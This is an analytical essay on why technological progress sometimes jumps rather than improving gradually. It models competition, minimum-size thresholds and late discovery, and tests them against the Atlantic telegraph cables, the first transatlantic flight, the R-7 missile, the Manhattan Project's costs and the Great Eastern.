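V ÷ C = (r + g) ÷ (r + h)

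At a discount rate of 5%, a monopolist who can wait installs the machine when a pound spent on it does about 2.2 times as much as a pound spent on the old method. That gain would have taken 23 years at the old rate of progress. Firms racing for the sole right to install the machine would have started earlier, when a pound did as much with either, and value for money would not have jumped. Under these assumptions, competition rather than good planning makes value for money improve gradually, and a patient monopolist produces larger jumps.

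However, competition can keep price changes gradual even if nobody invests early. In the running example, if customers paid 5 a year for ever for the work one machine does, the machine would be worth 100. But if anyone may install one, later entrants with cheaper machines will push the price down by 13% a year. The first machine's income is then worth only 5 ÷ (r + g), or 26.5, so nobody will install one until it costs that little, in year 19.6.

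That is the patient owner's date, but the investor makes no surplus. Customers pay the old price on the first day and a little less each year afterwards. Whether a historian would see a jump depends as much on the metric as on the number of competitors. She would see a change of pace but no jump in the prices customers paid, and nearly a fourfold gain if she compared the cost of the machine with the cost of buying the old service for ever.

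Prices can also hide a monopolist's jump. If a patent holder waits until the machine is very cheap and then charges just under the old price, customers get only slightly better value for money, and the jump appears in the monopolist's profits instead.

An owner can be patient without being a monopolist in the usual sense. Nobody else can put solar panels on a household's roof, so the household can wait for cheaper panels however many firms sell them. Investors hurry when rivals could take the same opportunity. The reason to wait also depends on whether buying now uses up the chance to buy later. A firm that hires a service afresh each month loses nothing by switching as soon as the new method is cheaper, so it has no reason to wait even if it has no rivals.

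When one owner controls many opportunities, waiting produces only one jump. In the earlier example of a thousand sites, each with a different use for the machine, a single owner with a 5% discount rate would install each machine 9.6 years after it broke even. Value for money would jump when the first machine was installed, and the other machines would follow as gradually as before.

Competition can also make firms wait. If everyone can learn from the first firm's mistakes, each would rather let another go first. In one of Hoppe's models, firms race if the technology is likely enough to work and wait if it is not. In another, two competitors can demand a higher expected profit before adopting than a monopolist would. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini describe a market in which one firm enters early with a poor product, while the other keeps developing, enters later with a better one and earns more.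 The later product could well be a large step forward. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two firms facing a very uncertain market don't race and instead adopt together on the date that is best for society.

A race may reduce the size of each advance as well as its profit. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that competing firms may cut development short and patent too early because they fear a rival will patent first, but they note that no systematic studies have measured how important this fear is.

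There is little direct evidence on timing. Thompson and Kuhn point out that patent races are hard to study because only the winner leaves a patent to find. Hoppe reports one good sign of pre-emption, from American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press than papers that still had a rival. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little evidence that firms were reacting to how many others had adopted or to their own place in the order of adoption. Firms' size and their expectations about prices mattered more.

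There is also some evidence that firms wait. Hoppe reports that uncertainty about future improvements discouraged makers of printed circuit boards from adopting the existing technology. In steel, the basic oxygen furnace was a major advance when it appeared in 1949, but the first large American producer did not adopt it until 1964. It accounted for only 12% of the country's steel capacity by 1968 and 80% by 1980. Although the furnace was profitable, some of the delay may have been sensible. One model in Hoppe's survey explains it by firms waiting for a new technology to improve before they buy.

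## Technologies that are useless below a minimum: the Atlantic crossings

Some technologies have a minimum requirement, a size, range or quality below which they do not do the job at all. Investors who are unsure about such a technology can't try a small version first, as they often can with others. A minimum requirement can also turn gradual progress into a jump. Atlantic crossings are a good case to study. Of the ten events that AI Impacts classes as large, robust jumps, Grace counts four that involve speed across the Atlantic: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight in 1919 and the first intercontinental missile in 1957.

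### Buckets and bridges

Suppose a town wants a bridge over a strait 1,000 metres wide. The bridge's value and cost follow the running example, so if the town builds at break-even, it starts in year 10. It builds nothing before then, because 900 metres of bridge would be useless. If the longest bridge elsewhere is 300 metres and that record has been growing by 5 metres a year, the new bridge is about 140 years ahead of the trend in length, although value for money hasn't jumped.

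The earlier example of toothpaste sold only by the bucket works the same way. Grace (2015) used it to explain why a sensible buyer might spend a great deal at once. There is little point in spending a little each year on something that needs a large sum to work at all, so unless the work has to proceed in stages, the buyer might as well save up and pay in one go. A reader of Grace's post added that the minimum need not be physical, since a small version that costs as much as a large one may as well not exist.

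A minimum can also hide progress in some other quality. In the earlier example of two competing methods, the old one's value for money doubled every 20 years, the new one's doubled every 5, and they drew level in year 20. Suppose that the new method is too unreliable for anyone to use until year 30. It then delivers 64 units per pound against the old method's 22.6, which is a jump of 30 years. In general,

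jump in years = (years since the new method drew level) × (old doubling time ÷ new doubling time − 1)

In this case, value for money also jumps. The town could have had its bridge in year 5 by paying 200, but it waited because the bridge was not worth that much. Users of the unreliable method could not have made it work sooner at any price. If buyers can reach the minimum by spending more, they will do so at about break-even, but if they can't, the technology may be well past break-even before anyone can use it.

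Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects most new technologies to start out worse than the ones they replace, but he has described an exception. A technology could be much better from the start if its fixed cost were a significant percentage of GDP and nobody could lower that cost by accepting higher running costs. Usually an inventor can do so by building a crude version that is cheap to set up and expensive to run, and selling it to the few customers who need it most. The size of the fixed cost matters because someone will normally pay a modest one as soon as the project is worth it. If the most anyone could raise in the running example were 25, the project would have to wait until year 20, when it would be worth four times its cost.

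Christiano thought such cases were rare, although a few could still have very large effects. The Atlantic crossings met only half of his condition, because a partial crossing was useless but a company or a newspaper prize could pay for a full one.

### The first non-stop flight

Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when aeroplanes appeared. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach 30 miles per hour, about the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the aircraft had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Even this overstates its lead, because the calculation compares the aircraft's top speed with the liner's average over thousands of miles.

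The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aircraft speeds kept rising while their range was still too short for the crossing. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in a modified bomber. They took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

The liner record rose from 14 knots in 1858 to about 26 in 1909, doubling about every 57 years. At that rate, a fourfold gain would take two doublings, or 114 years. It came ten years after the 1909 record, so the jump was equal to a little over a century of progress.

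AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* gives the flight's speed as 106 knots and the jump as 351 years of progress. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shape of the trend. On a straight-line trend, liners had gained about 0.24 knots a year and would have needed almost 340 years to gain the extra 80 knots. AI Impacts appears to have used a straight line here, but the jump is large with either trend.

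Most of the jump came from the wait for aircraft to gain enough range. Their speed rose from 30 miles per hour in 1903 to about 122 in 1919, doubling every eight years. If they had matched the speed of ships in 1903, the formula above gives 16 × (57 ÷ 8 − 1), or 98 years. The war may have lengthened the wait. The Daily Mail had offered a large cash prize for the crossing, but the competition stopped during the war, though air forces kept paying for better bombers.

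Aircraft with less range could cross in several hops, but too slowly to break a speed record. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, one crew took more than ten days to cross this way, far longer than a fast liner, even though their longest hop covered over half the ocean in about 15 hours.

The 1919 flight was a jump in speed, but it did not suddenly improve travel for passengers. It carried a crew of two and a great deal of fuel, and for the next two decades almost everyone who crossed the Atlantic still went by ship. The prize explains the flight's timing better than the value of a fast crossing does. Several teams prepared to fly as soon as peace returned, as one would expect when only the first to arrive gets paid. By the time aircraft were practical for passengers, speed records were advancing in smaller steps. AI Impacts finds jumps of 19 years in 1938 and 25 years in 1945.

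### The first intercontinental missile

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first missile able to reach another continent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at around 10,000 knots. In 1945 the record for an aircraft crossing the Atlantic was 288 knots.

For aeroplanes, range and speed are largely separate, and a slow one with enough fuel could have crossed. A ballistic missile has no such freedom. It burns its fuel early and coasts the rest of the way like a thrown stone, so its speed determines how far it goes. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest distance it can cover is

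range = v² ÷ g

where v is its speed when the engines stop and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, a missile must reach about 5 kilometres per second. It travels upward as well as forward, so its speed over the ground is lower, about 6,900 knots. This agrees with Grace's figure of about 7,000. Any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean would have been more than twenty times as fast as the 1945 aircraft.

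An observer in the early 1950s could have predicted roughly how large the jump in speed would be without knowing when it would come. A rocket's range grows with the square of its speed, so a rocket with a quarter of the necessary range already has half the necessary speed. Shorter-range rockets were therefore faster than aircraft well before they could cross an ocean. Grace argued that someone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than aircraft could have forecast the jump. It was not inevitable, because aircraft might have reached these speeds first if they had improved as quickly as rockets.

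AI Impacts puts the jump at about 500 years and certainly more than 100. It calculates that for a jump of less than 100 years, the missile's speed over the ground would have had to be below 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow would come down within 300 kilometres. The physics is right, but the 100-year lower limit also depends on the trend. The aircraft records of 1919 and 1945 imply that speed doubled every 18 years, and on an exponential trend through those two points, the R-7 is only about 80 years ahead.

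By Grace's rough calculation, the R-7 missile cut a warhead's flight time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. But according to the website New Space Economy, the R-7 was slow to prepare for firing, and its launch sites were too big to hide from American spy planes. It entered service in 1959, and better designs soon replaced it. The time from order to impact would be a better measure of its military value than flight time, and would show a much smaller improvement. The cost of each warhead likely to reach its target would be a better measure still. Speed certainly jumped in 1957, but if the value of missiles as weapons jumped at all, it probably did so with the R-7's successors.

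### A cable has to reach the other side

An undersea telegraph cable is useless until it reaches the far shore. In 1865 an Atlantic cable snapped and sank after a ship had laid 1,062 miles of it. Promoters had tried to reduce the minimum length that had to be laid under water in one stretch. In 1860 they surveyed a northern route through the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, where the longest underwater stretch would have been about 700 miles instead of nearly 2,000. But investors feared the ice and remembered that an earlier Atlantic cable had failed, and nobody built the northern line.

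People had already laid shorter cables where they were useful, such as under the English Channel and in the Mediterranean. A measure that includes these cables shows no great leap. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplied the amount of information a system could carry by the distance it could carry it, and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. The page has known errors, which AI Impacts thinks are unlikely to change this conclusion. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* finds jumps of 2,085 years in 1858 and 1,335 years in 1866 for a 140-character message.

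On the 1858 cable, Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took 16 hours and his 149-word reply took 10, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At the Queen's rate of about six words an hour, 140 characters would take about four hours, compared with nine days on a fast steamship. Grace calculated that a ship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. At the speed of the President's reply, the limit would have been about 3,200 words. AI Impacts chose 140 characters somewhat arbitrarily, and it would have found no jump for a long letter.

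One of the engineers tried to improve the signal by raising the voltage, which destroyed the insulation, and the cable failed within weeks. It had been too slow for commercial use, but it showed that a short, urgent message could be valuable. The British government used it to cancel orders for two regiments in Canada to sail home, and officials estimated that these two messages saved between £50,000 and £60,000.

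Eight years passed before another cable worked. Grace attributes most of this delay to a lack of support. Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind the project, could not raise enough money until 1864. After the 1865 cable broke, he and his partners formed a new company. The *Great Eastern* laid its cable in July 1866, then hauled up the broken one and completed it in September. The new cables at first carried about eight words a minute, roughly eighty times the speed of the Queen's message.

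### What the cable earned and what it was worth

The owners expected more business than they could handle. In a letter printed in the West Coast Times (*The Tariff Through the Atlantic Cable*, 1866), Cromwell Varley, a telegraph engineer, advised Field to set a price high enough to keep traffic within the cable's capacity. Otherwise, he warned, unsent messages would pile up until letters arrived sooner than telegrams. He doubted that even £1 a word would be enough. The company had forecast £540,000 a year in income from a single cable at a quarter of that price, assuming it carried five words a minute, day and night, for 300 days a year.

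The company adopted the higher price. Scientific American's *Cost to Message London Is "Exorbitant"* (1866) is a complaint about a £24 charge for a twenty-word message that should have cost £20. PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used* gives the opening rate as $10 a word with a ten-word minimum. The smallest message therefore also cost about £20, which was ten weeks' pay for a skilled workman.

Demand was much lower than Varley had feared. Over three months in 1867 the service carried 2,772 commercial messages and took in $2,500 a day while using only 5% of its capacity. The company then halved the price, and income rose to $2,800 a day, so traffic must have slightly more than doubled. Customers also shortened their messages with code words. PBS mentions a fireworks maker who used "festival" to mean a case of three mammoth torpedoes.

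At $2,500 a day, income came to roughly £190,000 a year. The new company had capital of about £600,000 and had forecast running costs of £25,000 a year for one cable. With a discount rate of 8% and a cable life of 25 years, the profits would have a present value of about £1.8 million, or three times the outlay, so the cable was worth laying if it was certain to work. But the investors of 1866 did not know that it would work, and all four earlier attempts had failed. If they thought it had a one in three chance, they could expect only to roughly break even.

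This crude estimate assumes that competition would not reduce income. It excludes repairs, which the cables soon needed, and the money that earlier investors had lost. The 1865 attempt alone had raised £600,000, and including that sum would bring the return on the whole effort much closer to its cost.

The cable was worth far more to the public than it earned. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, measured its effect on the cotton trade. Merchants bought cotton in New York, shipped it to Liverpool and had to guess what British mills would pay when it arrived. In July 1866 the cable cut the typical age of their latest news from Liverpool from ten days to about one. Steinwender collected daily prices and shipments for a year on either side of the change. The average price gap between the two cities fell by 35%, and the variance of the gap fell by 93%.

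Other things might have changed in the same year, so she also looked at the period before the cable, when bad weather delayed some mail ships more than others. The gap varied more when the news was older, as expected if slow news was the cause.

To put a value on the improvement, Steinwender treated any gap that remained after transport costs as a sign that merchants had shipped too much or too little. The resulting loss on each day's trade is at least

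(Liverpool price − New York price − transport cost)² ÷ (2 × (slope of demand + slope of supply))

where the slopes measure how much the price in each city moves when the quantity changes. The New York price is the one on the day the cotton was shipped. Doubling the gap quadruples the loss, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the worst mistakes. By this measure the annual loss fell from £837,703 to £109,314. The gain of £728,389 was about 8% of the value of the cotton exported, with a 95% confidence interval from £343,719 to £1,109,906.

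So the gain in this one trade probably exceeded the company's capital within a year. With the same discount rate and cable life as before, that gain would be worth about £7.8 million, and a one in ten chance of success would have justified the expense. Even at the bottom of the interval, a one in six chance would have been enough. Steinwender's figure leaves out other goods and later savings from holding less cotton in store. But it may overstate the gain from cotton in a normal year, because her data begin just after the American Civil War, when harvests were about half their former size and cotton was expensive.

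The cable therefore came later than was best for the public, though at about the right time for its investors. Investors collected perhaps £190,000 a year from all their customers, about a quarter of the estimated gain on cotton alone, and they had good reason to fear losing everything. A government that counted the full benefit would have had a strong case for funding another attempt much sooner after 1858.

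Unlike the flight of 1919, the cable of 1866 was a jump in value as well as speed, at least for merchants with urgent news. Most people benefited much later, because the opening price of a telegram was far more than they could afford. A French company laid a rival cable in 1869 and others followed. By 1884 the price had fallen to 1s 8d a word, a twelfth of the original rate, having halved about every five years.

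## Options discovered late: the atomic bomb

The promoters of the Atlantic cable knew what they wanted to build long before they could make it work. When nobody has thought of an option, nobody is watching its cost, which can fall past break-even and keep falling for years. If people recognise the option d years after its break-even date,

value ÷ cost = e^(gd)

where g is again the rate at which the cost falls.

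If nobody thinks of the project in the running example until year 20, ten years after break-even, it costs 25 by then and is worth four times its cost. A patient owner who had known about it all along would have started in year 19.6, so even a buyer with no rivals has no reason to wait any longer. The ratio of value to cost depends heavily on how fast the cost falls. If the cost fell by 2% a year, the project would be worth only 1.2 times its cost after the same ten years.

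A buyer can spend a large surplus on finishing sooner. Suppose a project is worth 100 and costs 25 if the work takes eight years, and each halving of the time doubles the cost. A buyer for whom the project is worthless unless it is finished within two years must pay the full 100. Performance jumps and spending is four times the eight-year cost, but value for money is no better than at break-even. With a four-year deadline, the buyer would pay 50 and keep a surplus of 50. A buyer with no fixed deadline pays to save another month only if that month is worth more than it costs, which usually also leaves some surplus.

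Grace suggested that something like this happened with the atomic bomb. On this account, America could have built its bombs much more cheaply, but it kept spending more to get them sooner, until they were only about as cost-effective as older weapons.

### From fission to Hiroshima

Before 1938, physicists dismissed atomic energy because they knew of no practical way to harness it, not because of its price. In the early 1930s they were splitting atoms with beams of charged particles, but only about one particle in a million hit a nucleus. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the hope of harnessing this energy "moonshine" (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). The next year, in Italy, Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without realising. Just before Christmas 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei were breaking in two, a process physicists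 named fission. Fission releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei, so a chain reaction looked possible.

A bomb was still a distant prospect. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a slightly lighter form of the metal. This form makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium, and it is very hard to separate because it is chemically identical to the rest. A single magnetic instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. In early 1941 Glenn Seaborg, at Berkeley, identified plutonium, a second possible bomb material, which a reactor could make from ordinary uranium.

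The American government made its first payment toward the atomic bomb, $6,000, in February 1940. Committees of experts reported in May and July 1941 that they could not promise a bomb in time to affect the war. The British MAUD Committee (1941) then changed American minds by concluding that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would have the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month. That November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) put the cost at between $80 million and $130 million, and expected bombs in significant numbers within three or four years. In December 1942 President Roosevelt approved $500 million, more than 80,000 times the first payment.

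The project tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later.

Grace wrote that America tried to build nuclear weapons basically as soon as it realised they were feasible. This is a fair description of what happened after July 1941, but not of the two and a half years before. Her argument for saving up and paying in one go also doesn't fit 1940, when it was not yet clear that a huge sum would be needed and the small amounts being spent went towards finding out.

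Grace puts the total cost at a "nominal" $19 billion, which is ten times too high. The table in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time. Gosling gives about $2.2 billion. Grace also gives the cost as roughly 1% of GDP in 1943, which fits the smaller sums, so she seems only to have misplaced a decimal point.

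### Why there was no feeble first version

The jump was so large because chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear ones change the atoms' nuclei, where far stronger forces act. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram. Hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in Grace's table, holds 142, and the next highest entry, the weakest nuclear source, holds about 584,000.

Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium would release about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The first bombs released only about 4,500 times as much energy as their weight in TNT, or about one part in 4,000 of that maximum, partly because most of their weight was not fissile material and much of the fissile material did not split. Even so, they were around 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives.

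But a technology with great potential can start out badly, as jet cars did. Why was the first nuclear explosive much better than TNT, rather than only slightly better?

Grace's answer was critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they split another nucleus. In a larger lump, more of them split nuclei before escaping, and above a certain size each generation of fissions is bigger than the last. The MAUD Committee pointed out that anything less than the critical amount is quite stable, so an inventor could not begin with a little uranium and a small explosion. Grace concluded that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and worked on them a little each year, they would have gone suddenly from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

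The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected in a comment that weak nuclear devices are possible. If the chain reaction starts too early, the bomb blows itself apart before releasing much energy, and the explosion can be well under a kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT). The United States later built the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon with a yield of about 10 tons. Gwern thought that if nothing so weak came before the first test in 1945, this might be because a full bomb was not much harder to make, uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, and the military wanted something bigger.

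One person replied that Grace had meant energy per kilogram. By that measure the Davy Crockett is no exception, since its projectile weighed about 35 kilograms and released as much energy as nearly 300 times its weight in TNT. They added that the real issue is how cost changes with size, and asked whether a weak device would have been much easier to make in 1945.

Physics allows small nuclear explosions, as Gwern said, but a weaker bomb would probably have saved very little money in 1945, because the fissile material was the expensive part. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculated that about 80% of the money went on the plants that made the material, and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The material was also scarce. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, used shipping records to work out that by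 mid-July 1945 Los Alamos had received just enough enriched uranium for one bomb of the Hiroshima type, which used 64 kilograms. It would not have had enough for a second until mid-September. A weaker bomb of the same design would still have needed a critical mass, and so a large share of that stock.

Critical mass explains why people saw no weak versions of the bomb between 1938 and 1945, but it cannot explain much of the jump, which equaled 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. As Grace noted in an earlier post, nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first test. If explosives had improved smoothly over that time, they would still have made about a thousand years of progress, at the old rate, every year. Anyone extending the old trend would have found that change of pace nearly as surprising as a jump.

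### Discovered late, or suddenly worth more?

The bomb largely fits the pattern of a late discovery, since heavy spending began soon after the idea and people had not rejected any earlier proposal as too expensive. Rutherford objected that the energy was out of reach, not that it cost too much. Cost mattered more once people believed a bomb was possible. Gosling writes that Britain could not afford a full programme while fighting for survival, and reluctantly let the Americans lead. In Japan, other needs took priority over the bomb effort as materials ran short. So some governments knew of the option and could not pay for it, but only after 1939.

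It is unclear how late the discovery came, because there is no record of what a bomb would have cost before 1939. Nobody can say when a bomb passed break-even, or whether it had done so by 1938. Some of the necessary tools were improving. The machines that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, were developed from a particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence first built in 1930. If Fermi had understood his experiment in 1934, a bomb programme could have started about four years sooner, but with worse equipment and without a war to justify the spending.

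The war could also explain the surplus, because it made every effective weapon more valuable. In the running example, a fourfold rise in value brings break-even forward by ten years. Suppose people learn of the project in year 5, when it costs 200. In peacetime it is worth 100, so they should wait. If a war raises its value to 400, they should start at once, and the project is worth twice its cost even though nobody discovered it late.

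Grace thought the war probably did help make the bomb worth its cost from the start. But this leaves the coincidence that the physics discovery came just before the largest war in history, and it is hard to see how either could have caused the other.

But the bomb also had value in peacetime. The MAUD Committee argued that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, since no country would want to be caught without such a weapon. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the war ended. This suggests that a bomb would soon have been worth building even without the war, though perhaps not at the price the United States paid.

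### What the explosive energy cost

The claim that the bomb was no cheaper than conventional explosives rests on one comparison. Grace estimated that making one more early bomb cost $25 million, compared with $21 million for TNT with the same energy. (Her post describes this as a 200-kiloton bomb, but the figures only make sense for 20 kilotons.) The bomb cost about 20% more than TNT by these figures, but 60% more in AI Impacts' later comparison.

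The estimates seem to differ because they date the same TNT price differently. The price, 44 cents a pound, comes from a congressional hearing on a 1918 spending bill. Adjusting it for inflation from 1918 to 1945 gives $21 million for 20,000 tons, as in Grace's post. The later page treats it as a 1920 price and so gets a lower estimate, because American prices rose by about a third between 1918 and 1920. Grace's estimate is better, but it still relies on a price from the First World War, and factories in the 1940s may have made TNT for much less.

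The pilot's guess of $25 million for the bomb is even weaker, and Wellerstein found that nobody at the time really kept track of the cost per bomb. Combining his two studies gives a slightly better estimate. One splits spending into plant and operations, which he takes to mean roughly start-up and day-to-day costs. The other estimates how much material each method had produced by the end of 1945.

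| Material | Bombs' worth by end of 1945 | Running cost of the plants, per bomb | Full cost of the plants, per bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 16.5 | $3 million | $24 million |
| Enriched uranium | 4 | $59 million | $251 million |

The pilot's $25 million therefore looks about right for a plutonium bomb if one includes the cost of building the plant at Hanford, Washington, but much too high for making one more bomb. Even after adding everything the project spent on operations at Los Alamos and on raw materials, a plutonium bomb comes to about $10 million, half the price of the TNT. These figures are rough because Wellerstein read the plutonium quantities off a barely legible graph and the totals leave out overheads.

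Value for money therefore depends mainly on how many bombs the cost of the factories is spread over. Brookings counts four devices built by August 1945, one of them unused. Enough TNT to match all four would have cost about $84 million, so the project as a whole spent more than twenty times as much for the same energy. With the factories already built, however, another plutonium bomb in late 1945 would have provided at least twice as much energy per dollar as TNT. Grace's estimate of near-equality falls between these two cases, and she was right that the first bombs were not good value. But once the factories were running, plutonium bombs probably did produce a jump in energy per dollar.

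### Energy is not destruction

Energy per dollar still doesn't fully measure what the buyers wanted. The MAUD Committee expected the bomb to be "considerably cheaper" than ordinary explosives for the energy released and the damage done. But it considered the concentrated destruction, the effect on morale and the saving in "air effort" far more important. So the saving in aircraft and crews, which Grace suggests was the real one, was part of the case for the bomb from the beginning.

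A single huge explosion wastes much of its energy. The National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that an atomic bomb would do only about a tenth as much damage as TNT with the same energy, although it noted that the British physicist G. I. Taylor had reportedly found no such loss. Geometry alone implies an even larger loss. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so the damaged area grows with the two-thirds power. A 20-kiloton bomb would wreck about as large an area as 740 well-spaced one-ton bombs.

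By the committee's estimate, a 20-kiloton bomb does as much damage as 2,000 tons of TNT, which would cost about $2 million. A B-29, the largest American bomber of the war, could carry up to ten tons, so delivering the TNT would take 200 flights. Each B-29 cost around $640,000, according to the discussion under Wellerstein's article. If one aircraft in fifty failed to return, four bombers and their crews would be lost, or about $2.6 million in aircraft. With fuel, maintenance and bases included, the raid might cost $5 million to $10 million.

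This would make it cheaper than a $25 million bomb, and perhaps no more expensive than a plutonium bomb made once Hanford was running. The estimate leaves out fire and radiation, and it assumes a loss rate, though actual rates varied greatly between campaigns. It also suggests that Grace was too confident that planes and crews cost much more than the explosives they carried, because an aircraft that survives can fly again and each raid uses up only a small part of its price.

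The same is true of the totals for the war. In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts the Manhattan Project at $20 billion up to August 1945, and all the bombs, mines and grenades that the United States bought from 1942 to 1945 at $31.5 billion. The project produced four devices for nearly two thirds of what those conventional weapons cost. Adapting 46 bombers to deliver atomic bombs, training their crews and supporting the base in the Pacific cost only $76 million.

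According to the Brookings study of their costs, the claim that nuclear weapons gave "a bigger bang for a buck" was still an untested assumption in 1950. Weapons improved so quickly after 1945 that the claim may soon have become true, but the two bombs dropped on Japan are poor evidence for it. If they were worth their price, it was because of their effect on the war, which nobody has a good way of valuing in dollars.

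### Paying for haste

The decisions of 1942 show how much expense and difficulty the project's leaders would accept for speed. In May its scientific leaders had to choose between four ways of making bomb material: three methods of enriching uranium, and a reactor to make plutonium. They could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. That autumn James Conant, one of the project's scientific administrators, called the centrifuge the "weakest horse", according to an account on the Nuclear Museum's website, and the project dropped it in November. For the other three, the project built full-scale factories without first building pilot plants. Gosling notes that engineers had to settle the designs before the research was finished, which led to repeated shutdowns and constant troubleshooting.

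Backing several methods can be sensible even if most turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a bomb is worth 100 if it is ready in time, and each method costs 10 and has an independent one-in-two chance of working in time. Backing one method gives an expected surplus of 40. Backing two gives 55, three gives 57.5 and four gives 53.75, so backing three is best. A buyer with plenty of time would spend less by trying the methods one at a time and stopping at the first success.

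In hindsight, plutonium was a much cheaper route to a bomb than enriched uranium. Hanford, which made the plutonium for two of the three devices exploded in 1945, cost $390 million. The enrichment plants cost about $1 billion, more than half the budget, and supplied the uranium for one bomb. But nobody could have known in 1942 that plutonium would be cheaper. DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, thought that it could mass-produce plutonium by 1945 at best, and that even this was unlikely. Conant believed that uranium had more potential as a weapon. The project also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite didn't work in the reactors, and it hardly used the heavy water.

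Even at the end, the project put speed ahead of saving material. After the July test, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, suggested reworking the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb to make several bombs of the more efficient type. Wellerstein reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because the change would take time.

This evidence supports Grace's view that America paid heavily for speed, but not the idea that it deliberately kept spending until the bomb was no better value than TNT. When the government committed to the project, it expected the bomb to cost much less than it did. The National Academy of Sciences committee guessed that devastating Germany's military and industrial targets would take 500,000 tons of conventional bombs. At 44 cents a pound, that much TNT would have cost $440 million, between three and six times the committee's forecast for the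 atomic programme. On those numbers the bomb would have been an excellent deal, with a surplus much like the one in the running example.

The MAUD Committee's forecasts were much too low. It had hoped that plants costing £5 million, or about $20 million, could produce a little over a kilogram of enriched uranium a day. The plants that reached that output in the autumn of 1945 had cost fifty times as much. The Hiroshima bomb also used nearly six times as much uranium as the committee had allowed for.

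Unforeseen difficulties, rather than speed, may therefore have used up much of the expected surplus. Nobody had to approve a $1.9 billion project in 1941. Each time the estimate rose, the money already spent could not be recovered, so the choice was between paying the rest and getting nothing. A government can make a sensible decision at every stage and still end up with a project that cost more in total than it was worth.

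Separating the cost of haste from the cost of bad forecasts would require knowing what an unhurried programme would have cost. Grace observed that other countries' later bomb projects were much cheaper than the American one. However, those countries already knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had spent a good part of their money finding out.

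## Projects built before they paid: giant ships, guns and railways

The Manhattan Project may have cost more than it was worth because its leaders underestimated the bill. A project is premature if it begins before its break-even date, perhaps because of a mistake like this, for prestige, or because someone else is paying. It may produce a jump in a feature such as size or speed, but not in value for money. A government that builds the project in the running example in year 0 gets only 25p of value for each pound it spends.

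Imitators should then hold off until costs catch up. Meanwhile the record stands, and its age gives a rough idea of how premature the first project was. If the next builder starts T years later, at break-even, then

first builder's cost ÷ value = e^(gT)

where g is the rate at which cost falls relative to value. In the running example, a wait of ten years implies that the first builder paid four times too much. A real advance in value should attract imitators much sooner, as the Atlantic cable of 1866 did.

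### A ship forty years ahead of the rest

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, a Victorian engineer, meant the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. At its launch in 1858, it was 692 feet long and about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019). Its owners expected its first American venture to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000, against overheads of $72,000. The remaining $48,000 covered less than ten days of the company's interest, which was $5,000 a day.

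The demand for passages to the Far East never appeared, and Grace adds that the cargo holds apparently never filled. The ship lost money for years before its owners sold it, and it later laid telegraph cable. When a rock tore a nine-foot gash in the hull, the ship was too large for the usual methods of repair.

No ship longer than the *Great Eastern* appeared until 1899, none with a larger gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) until 1901, and none with room for more passengers until 1913. If costs fell by 2% a year relative to value, the 41-year wait for a longer ship implies that the *Great Eastern* cost 2.3 times what it was worth. At 5% a year, the ratio would be almost eight.

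The earlier figure of about 400 years for the jump in size depends on how fast British warships were growing. The tonnage of the largest warship doubled once between 1701 and 1852, and the *Great Eastern* was another 2.6 doublings larger. AI Impacts puts the jump at 416 years by tonnage and 407 by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. But warships grew faster from 1804 to 1852, and at that pace the jump in tonnage would be only about 210 years.

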